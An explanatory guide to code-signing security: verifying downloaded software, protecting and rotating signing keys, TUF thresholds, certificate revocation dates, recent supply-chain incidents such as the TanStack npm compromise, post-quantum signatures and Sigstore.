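The first three checks take a minute or two and suit any download. The others are worth the effort for software that will run on many computers or handle sensitive data.

1. **Check where the file came from.** Go to the publisher's site through a bookmark or a known address, not through an advert, an email link or a page that claims a program is out of date. If a meeting invitation asks for a new version of Teams, open the copy of Teams already on the computer and update it from there.

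2. **Confirm that the signature is valid.** In Windows, open the file's Properties, select the signature under "Digital Signatures" and click "Details". The window should state that the signature is OK. In PowerShell, `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` followed by the file name should give the status "Valid". It isn't enough to see a familiar name in the list, because anyone can copy a signature from another program or write a real authority's name into a false certificate.

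3. **Compare the publisher's name with the expected one.** The best reference is an earlier release that is known to be genuine. Read the signer's name, not the issuer's. A certificate that Fox Tempest supplied came from "Microsoft ID Verified CS EOC CA 01", which a hurried user could take to mean that Microsoft made the program. Some applicants also swap similar letters. Zhao and colleagues found certificates for both "STELLAR PC SOLUTIONS" and a version with a lowercase l in place of the I. If the name looks right but something else seems odd, compare the company's country and town too.

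4. **Look at the dates.** A new certificate isn't suspicious in itself. Honest publishers have to replace theirs often under the 460-day limit, and users of Artifact Signing always have one less than four days old. It is more worrying if the certificate, the website and the company all appeared in the same month, as with TrustConnect. An old certificate isn't proof of honesty either, since resellers may sell one again shortly before it expires.

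5. **Check the file's reputation.** Search for its SHA-256 hash on VirusTotal, which doesn't require uploading the file. Several detections are a good reason to stop. A clean result means little for a file signed last week, because malware in Zhao and colleagues' data went an average of 51 days before detection. Waiting a few weeks before installing a new tool gives antivirus companies time to examine it. Don't delay security updates for this reason.

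6. **Compare the hash with one from an independent source**, such as the publisher's code repository or an email from a known contact. `Get-FileHash` calculates it on Windows. A matching hash also covers parts of the file that the signature may leave out. Some formats have regions outside the signature, and Unmitigated Risk's *How Microsoft Code Signing Became Part of a Trust Subversion Toolchain* criticises the maker of ScreenConnect for relying on one. The hash can't help if an attacker altered the program before the publisher calculated it.

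7. **Run it in a sandbox**, meaning an isolated virtual machine without real passwords or access to the company network. Look for new background services, new user accounts, connections to unknown servers and remote-control tools that nobody asked for. A quiet hour proves little. When Walton's team watched a computer infected by CylindricalCanine, the attackers waited days before sending the component that created a hidden administrator account.

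The first and third checks would have done the most in the three recent cases:

| Check | CylindricalCanine's malware, signed with DigiCert certificates | Fake Teams, signed through Fox Tempest | Fake Teams, signed by TrustConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A stranger sent it to a support team as a picture | An advert led to an imitation site | An email linked to it |
| Signature | Valid until DigiCert revoked the certificate | Valid until Microsoft revoked the certificate | Valid, and still valid after the revocation if signed earlier |
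| Publisher's name | A real company, but a genuine screenshot has no publisher | Somebody other than Microsoft | TrustConnect, not Microsoft |
| Dates | New certificate, as after any renewal | New certificate, as for all users of the service | New certificate, and a website only weeks old |

None of these checks reliably catches malware that a thief signs with a publisher's own key and distributes through the publisher's own site. The name and source are correct, and the thief may also have replaced the published hash. The remaining defences are to wait, test the program and limit what it can reach once installed.

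Anyone who finds that a signed file is malicious can send it to the authority named as the certificate's issuer, with the file's hash and the certificate's serial number. Zhao and colleagues found that authorities rarely look for abuse themselves and depend mainly on such reports. Cert Graveyard lists certificates found on malware, in a form administrators can use to block them.

If somebody has already run the file, the computer needs to be disconnected and checked for remote-support tools as well as the original program. Microsoft advises resetting the passwords of any accounts used to install such tools. Revoking the certificate will not remove anything the attackers have already installed.

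## Keeping signing keys and recovering when one is stolen

Users are unlikely to recognise malware signed with a publisher's stolen key. The publisher can do more to prevent such attacks, starting when it creates the key.

### Generating and storing the key

A publisher should create its private key inside a hardware module, which signs the hashes it receives and never releases the key. The module can be a USB token, a box in a data centre or a service rented from a cloud provider. If the key starts as a file on a laptop, copies may survive in backups or chat messages long after someone moves it somewhere safer.

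Since 1 June 2023, the CA/Browser Forum has required the private keys for publicly trusted code-signing certificates to be kept in a hardware module certified to at least FIPS 140-2 level 2 (a US government standard) or Common Criteria EAL 4+ (an international one). Before then, a publisher with an ordinary certificate could use an uncertified USB token if it promised to keep the token away from the signing computer between sessions.

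A publisher can now choose between three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the Forum's rules add | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's own module | Nothing beyond the certification | Someone takes the token and knows its PIN, or controls the computer it is plugged into |
| A key in a cloud provider's module | The key must stay inside the module, and the account must log every access, operation and change of settings | Someone steals a login that can request signatures |
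| An outside signing service | A stricter module (level 3), and either multi-factor login or authentication between servers | Someone steals the customer's credentials or breaks into the service |

The certificate authority has to verify that the signing key is kept in a hardware module. It can ship a token with the key already inside, accept an auditor's report, or accept a key attestation, which uses the module manufacturer's certificate to show that the module generated the key and won't export it.

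These rules don't apply to publishers who sign Linux packages, Android apps or model weights with their own keys, but the same kinds of hardware can protect those keys.

### Who can request a signature

A module stops a thief from copying the key, but an intruder who controls a computer connected to the module can still send it the hash of a malicious program and get back a valid signature. In their study of signed malware, Zhao and colleagues count both copying a publisher's key and gaining access to the machine that signs with it as theft.

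The publisher should therefore limit who can request signatures. Even a small team can require one person to request a release signature and another to approve it after comparing the file's hash with the build's. Developers can sign test builds with a separate key that customers' computers don't trust.

Building and signing should also happen on separate machines. A build downloads and runs a lot of other people's code, including compilers, libraries and installation scripts. If the same job signs the result, a malicious library may be able to reach the key. A signing machine needs only the finished file. It can check that the file came from the approved build, calculate the hash itself and pass the hash to the module, without installing any packages.

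This protects the key, but the signing machine will still sign a program that an attacker altered during the build. For important releases, a publisher can build the same source on two unconnected machines and compare the results, provided its tools produce identical files each time.

**Logging** matters most after something has gone wrong. For every signature, the publisher should record the file's hash, the time, the source code version, and who requested and approved it. The signing machine shouldn't be able to alter this log. If the module's own log shows a signature that matches no release, someone has misused the key. Apple keeps a record of the Mac software it has notarised, but a Windows publisher without a log may be unable to list its own genuine files. The publisher should keep the log for as long as anyone might install those files.

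### Offline roots and shorter lifetimes

A publisher that runs its own certificate authority or package repository should keep the root key offline, in a hardware security module locked in a safe. It needs the root key only a few times a year, to certify the subordinate keys it uses for everyday signing. Each subordinate key should sign only one kind of file, such as stable releases, test versions or model weights. If someone steals the key for test versions, the publisher can use the root key to replace it, and users can keep trusting the others. But these limits work only if users' software enforces them.

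The CA/Browser Forum doesn't let public certificate authorities sign software with a root key. To create a root, they must follow a written script under the control of several people, and a qualified auditor must watch the process or review a video of it. A small publisher can do without the auditor, but a script and a second person will catch many mistakes.

Microsoft proposed the current 460-day limit on publicly trusted code-signing certificates, and the CA/Browser Forum passed it with seven certificate authorities in favour and two abstaining. The limit shortens the time in which a thief can make new signatures, but it doesn't shorten how long timestamped signatures stay valid. The publisher should also create a new key at each renewal, because a thief with a copy of the old key can keep signing if the new certificate uses the same key.

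A timestamp authority's certificate can last 135 months, but the authority may use the private key for only the first 15 months and must remove it from the signing hardware within 18 months. Computers can therefore check an old timestamp for more than a decade, while a thief has much less time to steal a working key.

### The Update Framework

An updater that accepts one built-in public key, as Notepad++ could have used, is safe until someone steals the matching private key. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification that divides the power to approve updates among several keys. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF doesn't depend on what the files contain, so publishers can use it for model weights as well as programs.

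TUF has four main roles, each with its own key or keys:

| Role | What its keys sign | Attack it helps to stop | Where the keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for every role | Continued use of a stolen key after the publisher replaces it | Offline |
| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Substitution of a malicious or wrong file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets list | Mixing lists from different releases into a combination that never existed | Can be online |
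| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an early expiry date | Freezing users on old information so that they miss a security fix | Online, because a program renews it automatically |

The publisher uses TUF's timestamp to state what is current, whereas the timestamp on a Windows signature is a third party's statement of when that signature existed.

Suppose Fernhollow, the invented publisher from earlier examples, uses TUF. Its updater first checks for a newer root file, then downloads the timestamp file, checks its signature and expiry date, and reads the hash of the current snapshot. The snapshot gives the version of the targets list, which gives the hash and size of the new installer. The updater rejects an installer that doesn't match. It also rejects any list older than one it has already received, which stops an attacker from sending users back to a release with known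 flaws.

If an attacker breaks into Fernhollow's server and steals the timestamp key, they can keep declaring an old snapshot current, which delays updates. But they can't get a malicious file installed unless they also have enough of the targets keys. Fernhollow can also let another team use its own key to sign only certain files, such as model weights, and can withdraw that permission by signing a new list that omits the team's key.

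Replacing the root takes two sets of signatures. An updater that trusts version 4 will accept version 5 only if enough of version 4's keys and enough of version 5's keys have signed it. The old keys' signatures show that people the updater already trusts approved the change, and the new keys' signatures show that their holders can use them. The updater moves forward one version at a time, so a laptop that has been off for two years can still check each new root in turn. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, documents a tool that stops after accepting 32 new roots in one refresh.

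This replacement requires no action by the user, unlike removing a custom root from Windows. But an attacker who steals enough of the old root keys can replace them with their own. The specification advises publishers to assume in that case that users' machines have been taken over, and calls safe recovery "nearly impossible". TUF doesn't protect the first installation either, because the original root keys arrive with the updater.

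### How many keys to require

"Enough" keys in TUF means a threshold that the publisher sets. Suppose Fernhollow gives five people one root key each and requires three signatures. If a thief has a 0.05 chance of getting each key, independently of the others, the chance of getting three or more is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The three terms cover the theft of exactly three, four and five keys. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. With a single key, the chance would be 0.05, about 43 times as high.

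Key thefts are seldom independent. Five tokens from one manufacturer can share a flaw, and five people may all sign on the same infected laptop. If there is a 0.01 chance of an event that exposes every key at once, and each key's total risk is still 0.05, the chance of losing three or more of the five keys is about 0.011. That is nine times what it would be if the thefts were independent. If all the risk comes from shared events, the chance is 0.05, and the extra keys don't reduce it. Buying tokens from different makers and keeping them in different places probably helps more than adding a sixth key.

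Keys also get lost. A token fails, or its owner leaves the company and forgets the PIN. If each key has a separate 0.05 chance of being lost, the choice of threshold looks like this:

| Signatures required, out of five | Chance that a thief has enough keys | Chance that the publisher has too few |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.0000003 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
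| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.23 |

A threshold of three is a sensible compromise only while all five keys are safe. Once a thief has one key, they need only two of the other four, and the chance of their getting them is 0.014. Losing a key raises the risk of a lockout to 0.014 as well. Fernhollow should therefore replace a missing key promptly, while it still has three others to approve the new root.

Windows accepts a program with one valid signature, so it can't enforce a threshold like this. A publisher can still apply one internally, with a module that signs only after several people have unlocked it.

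### Choosing the revocation date

A Windows publisher whose signing key is stolen has to ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate. The revocation date matters because signatures timestamped before it normally stay valid. The thief can't backdate malware by changing their computer's clock, because the timestamp comes from a third party.

Suppose an authority issues Fernhollow a certificate on 1 March. Fernhollow signs and timestamps a release on 5 March, and a thief copies the key on 10 March. The thief signs and timestamps malware on 12 March, and a researcher finds it on 20 March.

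| Revocation date | Fernhollow's release of 5 March | Malware of 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Invalid | Invalid |
| 10 March | Valid | Invalid |
| 20 March | Valid | **Valid** |

The date of discovery is the worst choice here, although it is the one people would naturally write on a form. The date of the theft gives the right result for both files. It would also invalidate any genuine release that Fernhollow signed between 10 and 20 March, so Fernhollow would have to sign those again.

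The Forum requires an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that its key was compromised. The authority can backdate the revocation, and the rules recommend using the earliest date of suspected compromise. If Fernhollow guessed 14 March, the malware's signature would remain valid. When the evidence is unclear, it is better to pick an earlier date and re-sign more releases, which is much easier with a good signing log.

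Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) drew attention to timestamped malware that still passed the Windows check after its certificate was revoked. They proposed "hard revocations", which cancel everything signed with a certificate. This suits cases where the certificate belongs to a criminal who never made honest software, but it can seriously harm a publisher with years of genuine releases, because those are cancelled too.

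Even a correctly dated revocation takes time to reach users. An authority must publish a new list of revoked code-signing certificates at least every seven days, and each list can stay valid for up to ten days. If Fernhollow's authority published a list on 20 March and revoked the certificate on 21 March, the next list might not appear until 27 March. A computer that had saved the earlier list could keep using it until 30 March.

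### How well revocation works

*The Broken Shield*, a conference talk by Kim (2018), explains that revocation works only if someone discovers the compromised certificate promptly, the authority chooses a revocation date that covers all the malware, and the information reaches users' computers.

Revocation has a poor record. Zhao and colleagues found a revocation rate of only 17.6%. Nearly 23% of revocation dates were inaccurate, according to a summary of their conference talk. Earlier, in *The Broken Shield*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found failures in distributing revocations, which left computers trusting revoked certificates. Symantec's article on that research, *Code Signing*, gives an average delay of 171 days between discovery and revocation. The Forum has since tightened its rules, so the delay may now be shorter.

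These figures shouldn't discourage a publisher from reporting a theft. The 17.6% covers certificates that criminals obtained in many ways, often without anyone reporting them. An authority has to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if its owner asks in writing, so a publisher who notices the theft has a much better chance of getting it revoked.

### OpenAI replaces its Mac certificate

On 31 March 2026, attackers got malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library. An automated job that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version. The job had access to the signing certificate and notarisation credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex.

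OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malicious code probably didn't steal the certificate, partly because of the order of the job's steps. OpenAI treated the certificate as compromised anyway. It hired an outside investigation firm, published new builds under a new certificate and worked with Apple to block notarisation of new software under the old one. It also checked past notarisations and found only its own.

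OpenAI announced all this on 10 April but scheduled the revocation for 8 May to give users four weeks to update. Revoking the certificate could make macOS block new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine older apps. In the meantime, a newly signed fake app would lack notarisation, so macOS would block it unless the user overrode the warning. OpenAI said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

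Axios reported in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) that an attacker could have tricked the App Store as well as users' devices. That probably overstates the danger, because notarisation is for Mac software distributed outside the App Store.

A Windows publisher couldn't safely copy this timetable. Windows has no notarisation step to block new malware while the old certificate remains valid, and the Forum's 24-hour rule allows little delay. An authority may postpone a revocation if a software supplier such as Microsoft asks, but the publisher can't decide that alone.

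OpenAI traced the incident to its own settings. The job identified an outside component by a movable label instead of pinning an exact version, and its settings did not require a waiting period before it used newly released packages. Both problems are easy to fix. Keeping the signing credentials out of a job that downloads packages would have given more protection, because a pinned version can also be malicious.

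### Recovery steps

For a publisher, the order matters:

1. Stop signing, cut off the intruder's access and save the logs before cleaning any machine.
2. Find out how the intruder got in and fix it. Otherwise they can take the replacement key too.
3. Establish the earliest possible date of the theft, and list every genuine file signed since then.
4. Ask the authority to revoke the certificate, and agree on the date. If the key belonged to a custom root, tell users how to remove that root, because no higher authority can revoke it.
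5. Create a new key in hardware and request a new certificate. The Forum lets authorities issue one to the victim of a documented theft, but normally not to a publisher that has been through two.
6. Rebuild the affected releases from source code that someone has checked, then sign them. Re-signing existing files could give a valid signature to something the intruder altered.
7. Deliver the update before the old version stops working. An updater pinned to the stolen key can't recognise the new one unless the publisher planned for this, with TUF or a spare public key built in from the start.
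8. Publish the dates, the new certificate's thumbprint and the hashes of all genuine files in more than one place. The hashes also help people who have copies of model weights from elsewhere.

Users should update from inside the program or from the publisher's usual site. Criminals can use news of a theft as an excuse to send fake updates, and OpenAI warned its users about installers that arrive by email, message or advert. Administrators should also remove the old certificate from their Trusted Publishers lists and application-control rules. Anyone who installed a file signed after the theft should compare its hash with the published list. If the hash isn't listed, they should treat the computer as infected, even if Windows now rejects the signature.

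### Post-quantum signatures

A large quantum computer could calculate a publisher's private key from the public one, letting an attacker sign malware in the publisher's name without breaking into anything. If the attacker could also calculate a timestamp authority's private key, they could backdate the malware to before any revocation date. Only a revocation that also cancelled all the publisher's legitimate releases would then stop it.

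The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later", according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. It is most serious for devices with a public key built into hardware. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures, which owners may be unable to add after buying a device (MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

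Replacements include ML-DSA, a US standard for general use, which relies on problems about lattices (grids of points in many dimensions). SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions. Stern (2026) lists LMS and XMSS as the NSA's choices for signing software and firmware. An LMS or XMSS key contains a fixed number of one-time keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A publisher therefore can't simply restore such a key from an old backup, because the publisher might then reuse one-time keys.

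Windows publishers can't yet buy a publicly trusted certificate for a post-quantum signing key. The CA/Browser Forum allows only RSA, ECDSA and DSA keys, and a large quantum computer could break all three. In the Forum's *2026-05-14 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026), Microsoft's representative said the company had no current plans to accept post-quantum roots for code signing. She expected composite signatures, which combine an old algorithm with a post-quantum one, and thought support would probably arrive during 2027. Hardware modules were lagging behind.

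US agencies have until the end of 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. At the sizes people use, it is slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. Anthropic still rates ML-DSA among the strongest algorithms available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in this type of lattice. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s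 findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* points out that the attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA.

### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*). The companies said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner.

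The statement doesn't name an algorithm or mention signatures, certificates or code signing, so it isn't evidence either that anyone can forge a software signature or that current signatures are safe. Because the companies are withholding their methods, publishers can't work out for themselves whether signatures are at risk.

Three days earlier, the investor Nic Carter had guessed that a laboratory might have found a faster way to factor large numbers or compute discrete logarithms on ordinary computers (The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026)). RSA signatures depend on the first problem being hard and ECDSA signatures on the second, so a big enough advance in either would seriously affect code signing. The statement neither confirms nor rules out Carter's guess.

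Publishers can begin preparing before they have the answer by listing every signing key and every product with a built-in public key, starting with devices whose keys they can't replace. A publisher that controls its own updater doesn't have to wait for Microsoft, because TUF works with any signature algorithm.

However, Fernhollow should avoid relying on one algorithm. If all five root keys use ECDSA, a mathematical break in it would expose all of them, and requiring three signatures would give no protection. The independent cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers recommend combining algorithms based on different mathematics. Fernhollow could require both an ECDSA and an SLH-DSA signature on each new root, so that a forger would have to break both algorithms.

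## Signing with short-lived certificates and a public log

A publisher with a long-lived signing key has to protect it for years. Sigstore avoids this by creating a new key for each signature and discarding it within minutes. Users check which account or build job made the signature, and a public log records when it was made. But the signature now depends on a login provider, Sigstore's servers, and sometimes a build service.

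### Signing a release

Suppose a developer at Fernhollow signs a release at 14:02. Sigstore's documentation describes the process:

1. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line program, creates a key pair in memory.
2. The developer logs in to Google, Microsoft or GitHub, which returns a signed token that identifies the account.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that contains the key, the account and the login provider. It also enters the certificate in a public certificate log.
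4. Cosign signs the release with the private key.
5. Cosign sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log, which records them with the time.
6. Cosign discards the private key without ever writing it to disk.

An automated build job can sign the same way. The build service gives the job a token that names the source repository and the workflow, so nobody has to log in.

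Rekor's record of the time keeps the signature valid after the certificate expires, as a timestamp does for a Windows signature. The log's operator could still enter a slightly wrong time, which Sigstore's *Security model* says is much easier over short periods than long ones. An organisation concerned about this can add a separate timestamp authority.

Sigstore's designers also wanted to avoid revocation. Someone who breaks into the developer's laptop the day after signing will find no signing key. But if an intruder uses the developer's account to sign malware, Fernhollow can't ask an authority to revoke the certificate, so it has to get users to block the file by its hash.

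### Checking who signed it

Cosign checks the release by confirming that the signature matches the file, that the certificate chains to Fulcio's root and appears in the certificate log, and that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. Anyone with a free Google account can sign a file that passes these checks.

The user therefore has to tell Cosign which identity to expect (`--certificate-identity`) and which login provider to expect it from (`--certificate-oidc-issuer`). The provider matters because two providers can vouch for the same email address, and one of them may not have checked who owns it. A user who accepts any identity will accept malware that a stranger signed under the stranger's own name.

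Some projects build with a shared workflow from another repository. The certificate's main identity field then names the repository that holds the workflow, so every project that uses the workflow gets the same identity. The user also has to check a separate field that names the source repository.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

Rekor stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that lets anyone check a single entry without downloading the whole log. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, called the root hash. The root hash depends on every entry, and the log signs it at regular intervals.

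Suppose a log has eight entries, with hashes h1 to h8. Hashing h1 and h2 together gives h12, hashing h12 and h34 together gives h1234, and so on. The root hash is the hash of h1234 and h5678 together.

Suppose Fernhollow's signature is the third entry. To prove this, the log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The user's computer then does the rest:

1. It hashes Fernhollow's entry to get h3.
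2. It hashes h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the signed root hash.

If the entry isn't in the tree, nobody knows a practical way to find three other hashes that would give the right answer.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, report that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures in its first 13 months. A log with that many entries needs at most 26 hashes per proof. A log with about a billion entries (2^30) needs 30, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

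This proof covers one version of the tree. A **consistency proof** shows that a later version still contains everything in an earlier one. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and has eight today. The log supplies h1234, h56 and h78. A checker hashes h1234 with h56 to get yesterday's root. It then hashes h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get today's root. If both results match the roots the log signed, the operator has added entries at the end without changing any earlier ones.

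A dishonest operator could still show one log to Fernhollow and a second log, containing a false entry, to Fernhollow's users. Each log would pass its own proofs. To catch this, people have to compare the signed roots they have received. Two signed roots that no consistency proof can connect are strong evidence against the operator.

The proofs also don't show that an entry is legitimate. If a thief signs malware through the developer's account, the log will record it like any other signature, and only Fernhollow knows that it made no release that day. *Security model* makes users responsible for watching for their own identities, and warns that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the logs. Sigstore's overview is too optimistic, because it treats an entry as a sign that the signer is watching. Fernhollow should set up an automatic alert for new entries under its identity and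 compare each one with its list of releases.

### Attestations on npm and PyPI

npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, introduced provenance attestations based on Sigstore in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). They go with trusted publishing but do a different job. In trusted publishing, a build job shows the registry a short-lived token to get permission to upload. For an attestation, the job uses a token to get a Sigstore certificate and signs a statement of where the package came from. The registry publishes the statement, so users can check it later.

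The Rust package registry, crates.io, records the repository and commit behind each trusted upload but doesn't provide a signed attestation.

If Fernhollow publishes a package this way, a user can check that it came from the file `release.yml` in Fernhollow's repository rather than from an intruder's laptop. The certificate also names the branch or tag that the job ran from, and a tag usually changes with every release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, looked at 165 packages with at least two such signatures. A rule that compared the certificate's full identity from one release to the next raised an alert for 75.8% of them, but leaving out the branch or tag cut this to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking branch names only for projects that maintain old versions on separate branches.

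Estimates of how many packages have attestations differ widely. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations or similar records on the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found attestations on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones, but counted only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. Registries contain many abandoned packages, which probably explains much of the gap. The higher figures are a better guide to what a developer is likely to install.

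### Malware with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the attacker uploaded them through the project's own trusted-publishing setup. The malware ran during installation and stole passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm.

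The attack started with a workflow that measured how proposed changes affected code size. This workflow ran code from outsiders' proposals and shared a cache of downloaded packages with the release workflow. The attacker submitted a proposal that put malicious files in the cache, then withdrew it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow loaded the malicious files. Their code took the release job's identity token from memory and used it to publish to npm.

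All the packages had valid attestations. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch. A user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the malware.

The attestations still gave investigators a place to start. They tied the uploads to one workflow, which pointed to a compromised build rather than an upload made with a maintainer's stolen password. The workflow's history showed that GitHub had marked both runs behind the uploads as failed, and that the workflow had skipped its own publishing step because the tests failed. SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. But the alert would have worked only because the attacker made a mistake, and TanStack's *Postmortem* lists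 the broken tests as luck.

The SLSA project says npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Build Level 2, not the Level 3 that several reports attributed to the packages' attestations. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and signed provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build can't tamper with another's cache or reach the keys that sign provenance. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the correction is fair because the attacker needed to do both.

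A similar attack followed three weeks later. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, reports that an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code without review, then had the company's workflows build it. As a result, at least 32 npm packages containing malware had valid provenance. Level 3 isolation wouldn't have helped, since the build service correctly built the code it received. SLSA has separate attestations for source code, which record whether a change was reviewed. A user who required those might have rejected the packages.

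Trusted publishing is still useful despite these cases. In a census of npm malware since April 2023, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions that attackers sent through a project's own trusted publisher, about 3% of the total. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists 18 cases, and stolen long-lived credentials caused or contributed to up to ten of them. Trusted publishing removes the need for some of those credentials, but not for the GitHub tokens involved in several cases.

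Trusted publishing also makes the build workflow a more attractive target. Five of the 18 cases began with workflows that outsiders could trigger, and the survey had warned about poisoned caches before the attack on TanStack. A project that uses trusted publishing should never run outsiders' code in a workflow that shares a cache with its release job. The project can also require a person to approve each release. TanStack complained that trusted publishing involves no such review, but npm now offers staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves the release with a second login factor.

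Rebuilding a package from its source on a separate system can expose a compromised build, because the two builds won't match. Solarin and colleagues automated this for 34,005 packages, ignoring differences in documentation and other content that doesn't run. Among npm packages without attestations, 50.9% could be rebuilt far enough to compare, and 52.9% of those matched, so the method verified about 27% overall. For crates.io the figure was about 65%. Most failures had harmless causes, such as a newer version of a build tool, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of an attack.

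Attestations help only modestly with rebuilding packages. Some workflows change the source code, commit the change and then build the package, but the attestation records the commit that started the workflow, which lacks that change. For the same set of packages, using the recorded details instead of guessing them raised the share of rebuilds that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Sigstore's own root of trust

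With Sigstore, publishers don't need a long-lived signing key, but the user's computer still needs trusted copies of the root certificate for Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, and the logs' public keys. Cosign downloads these through The Update Framework and checks them using a built-in root file. Five keyholders from different companies and universities control the root.

An organisation can run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor. This keeps its employees' email addresses and the names of unreleased products out of a public log. GitHub has its own instance too. Users of a private instance need its root, and Sigstore's *Configuring Cosign with Custom Components* and the Sigstore guide to custom instances describe several ways to provide it:

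| How the program gets its root | What it contains | Who keeps it current |
|---|---|---|
| Built in | The public instance's starting keys | Sigstore, through automatic updates |
| A private instance's root file, installed once | The private instance's starting keys | The organisation, through its own automatic updates |
| A trusted-root file (`--trusted-root`) | Certificates and public keys | Whoever distributes the file |
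| A trust-configuration file (`--trust-config`) | The same, plus the addresses of the authority and logs | Whoever distributes the file |
| Environment variables such as `SIGSTORE_ROOT_FILE` | One certificate or key each | Whoever sets them |

The last three don't update automatically, so if the organisation replaces a stolen key, machines with an old copy of the file will still trust the stolen key.

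Replacing this configuration has much the same effect as adding a root to Windows. An attacker who gets a user's computer to trust the attacker's own certificate authority and logs can issue a certificate with Fernhollow's exact identity, name Google as the login provider, and sign malware. The check will succeed even if the user specifies the right identity and provider, because the attacker put both in the certificate. The Merkle proof will also pass because the attacker built the tree, and Fernhollow will find no record of the forged certificate in the public log.

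A false trust-configuration file can also harm people who sign. The file sets the certificate authority's address, so their computers may send login tokens to the attacker, who could use them to get genuine certificates in the victims' names before the tokens expire.

The damage is narrower than with a machine-wide custom root because it affects only programs that read the altered configuration. But one of those programs may control what an entire company runs. SUSE, which makes a controller that checks software containers before they start, warns administrators that downloading the instance's keys unsafely could leave the controller configured with compromised data.

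An administrator should therefore send the first root file through the company's management system, or compare its hash with one obtained by another route. An audit for added roots should cover Cosign's `.sigstore/root` folder in each user's home directory, any environment variable that begins with `SIGSTORE_`, and build scripts, where a single added option can change the root. The team that monitors a private log should be separate from the one that runs it, because no outsider will be checking the log.

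### Accounts, privacy and late detection

Fulcio accepts a valid login token as proof of identity, so anyone who takes over an account can create signatures in the owner's name. This danger is realistic, since phishing started five of the 18 cases in the survey, including one where the victim used one-time codes. The survey recommends passkeys, which don't work on a fake login page.

An account thief is still easier to deal with than someone who has copied a key, because the thief can sign only while they have access to the account, and each signature that Sigstore users will accept appears in a public log. A publisher that uses passkeys and watches the log is probably safer with Sigstore than with a key file on a laptop. If it does neither, a hardware token would be a better choice.

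Names can also pass to new owners. If Fernhollow lets its domain expire, whoever registers it next can recreate the developer's email address and sign under it. Users who wrote that address into their checks would accept the new owner's signatures, so a publisher should keep its old domains and tell users when an identity is no longer in use.

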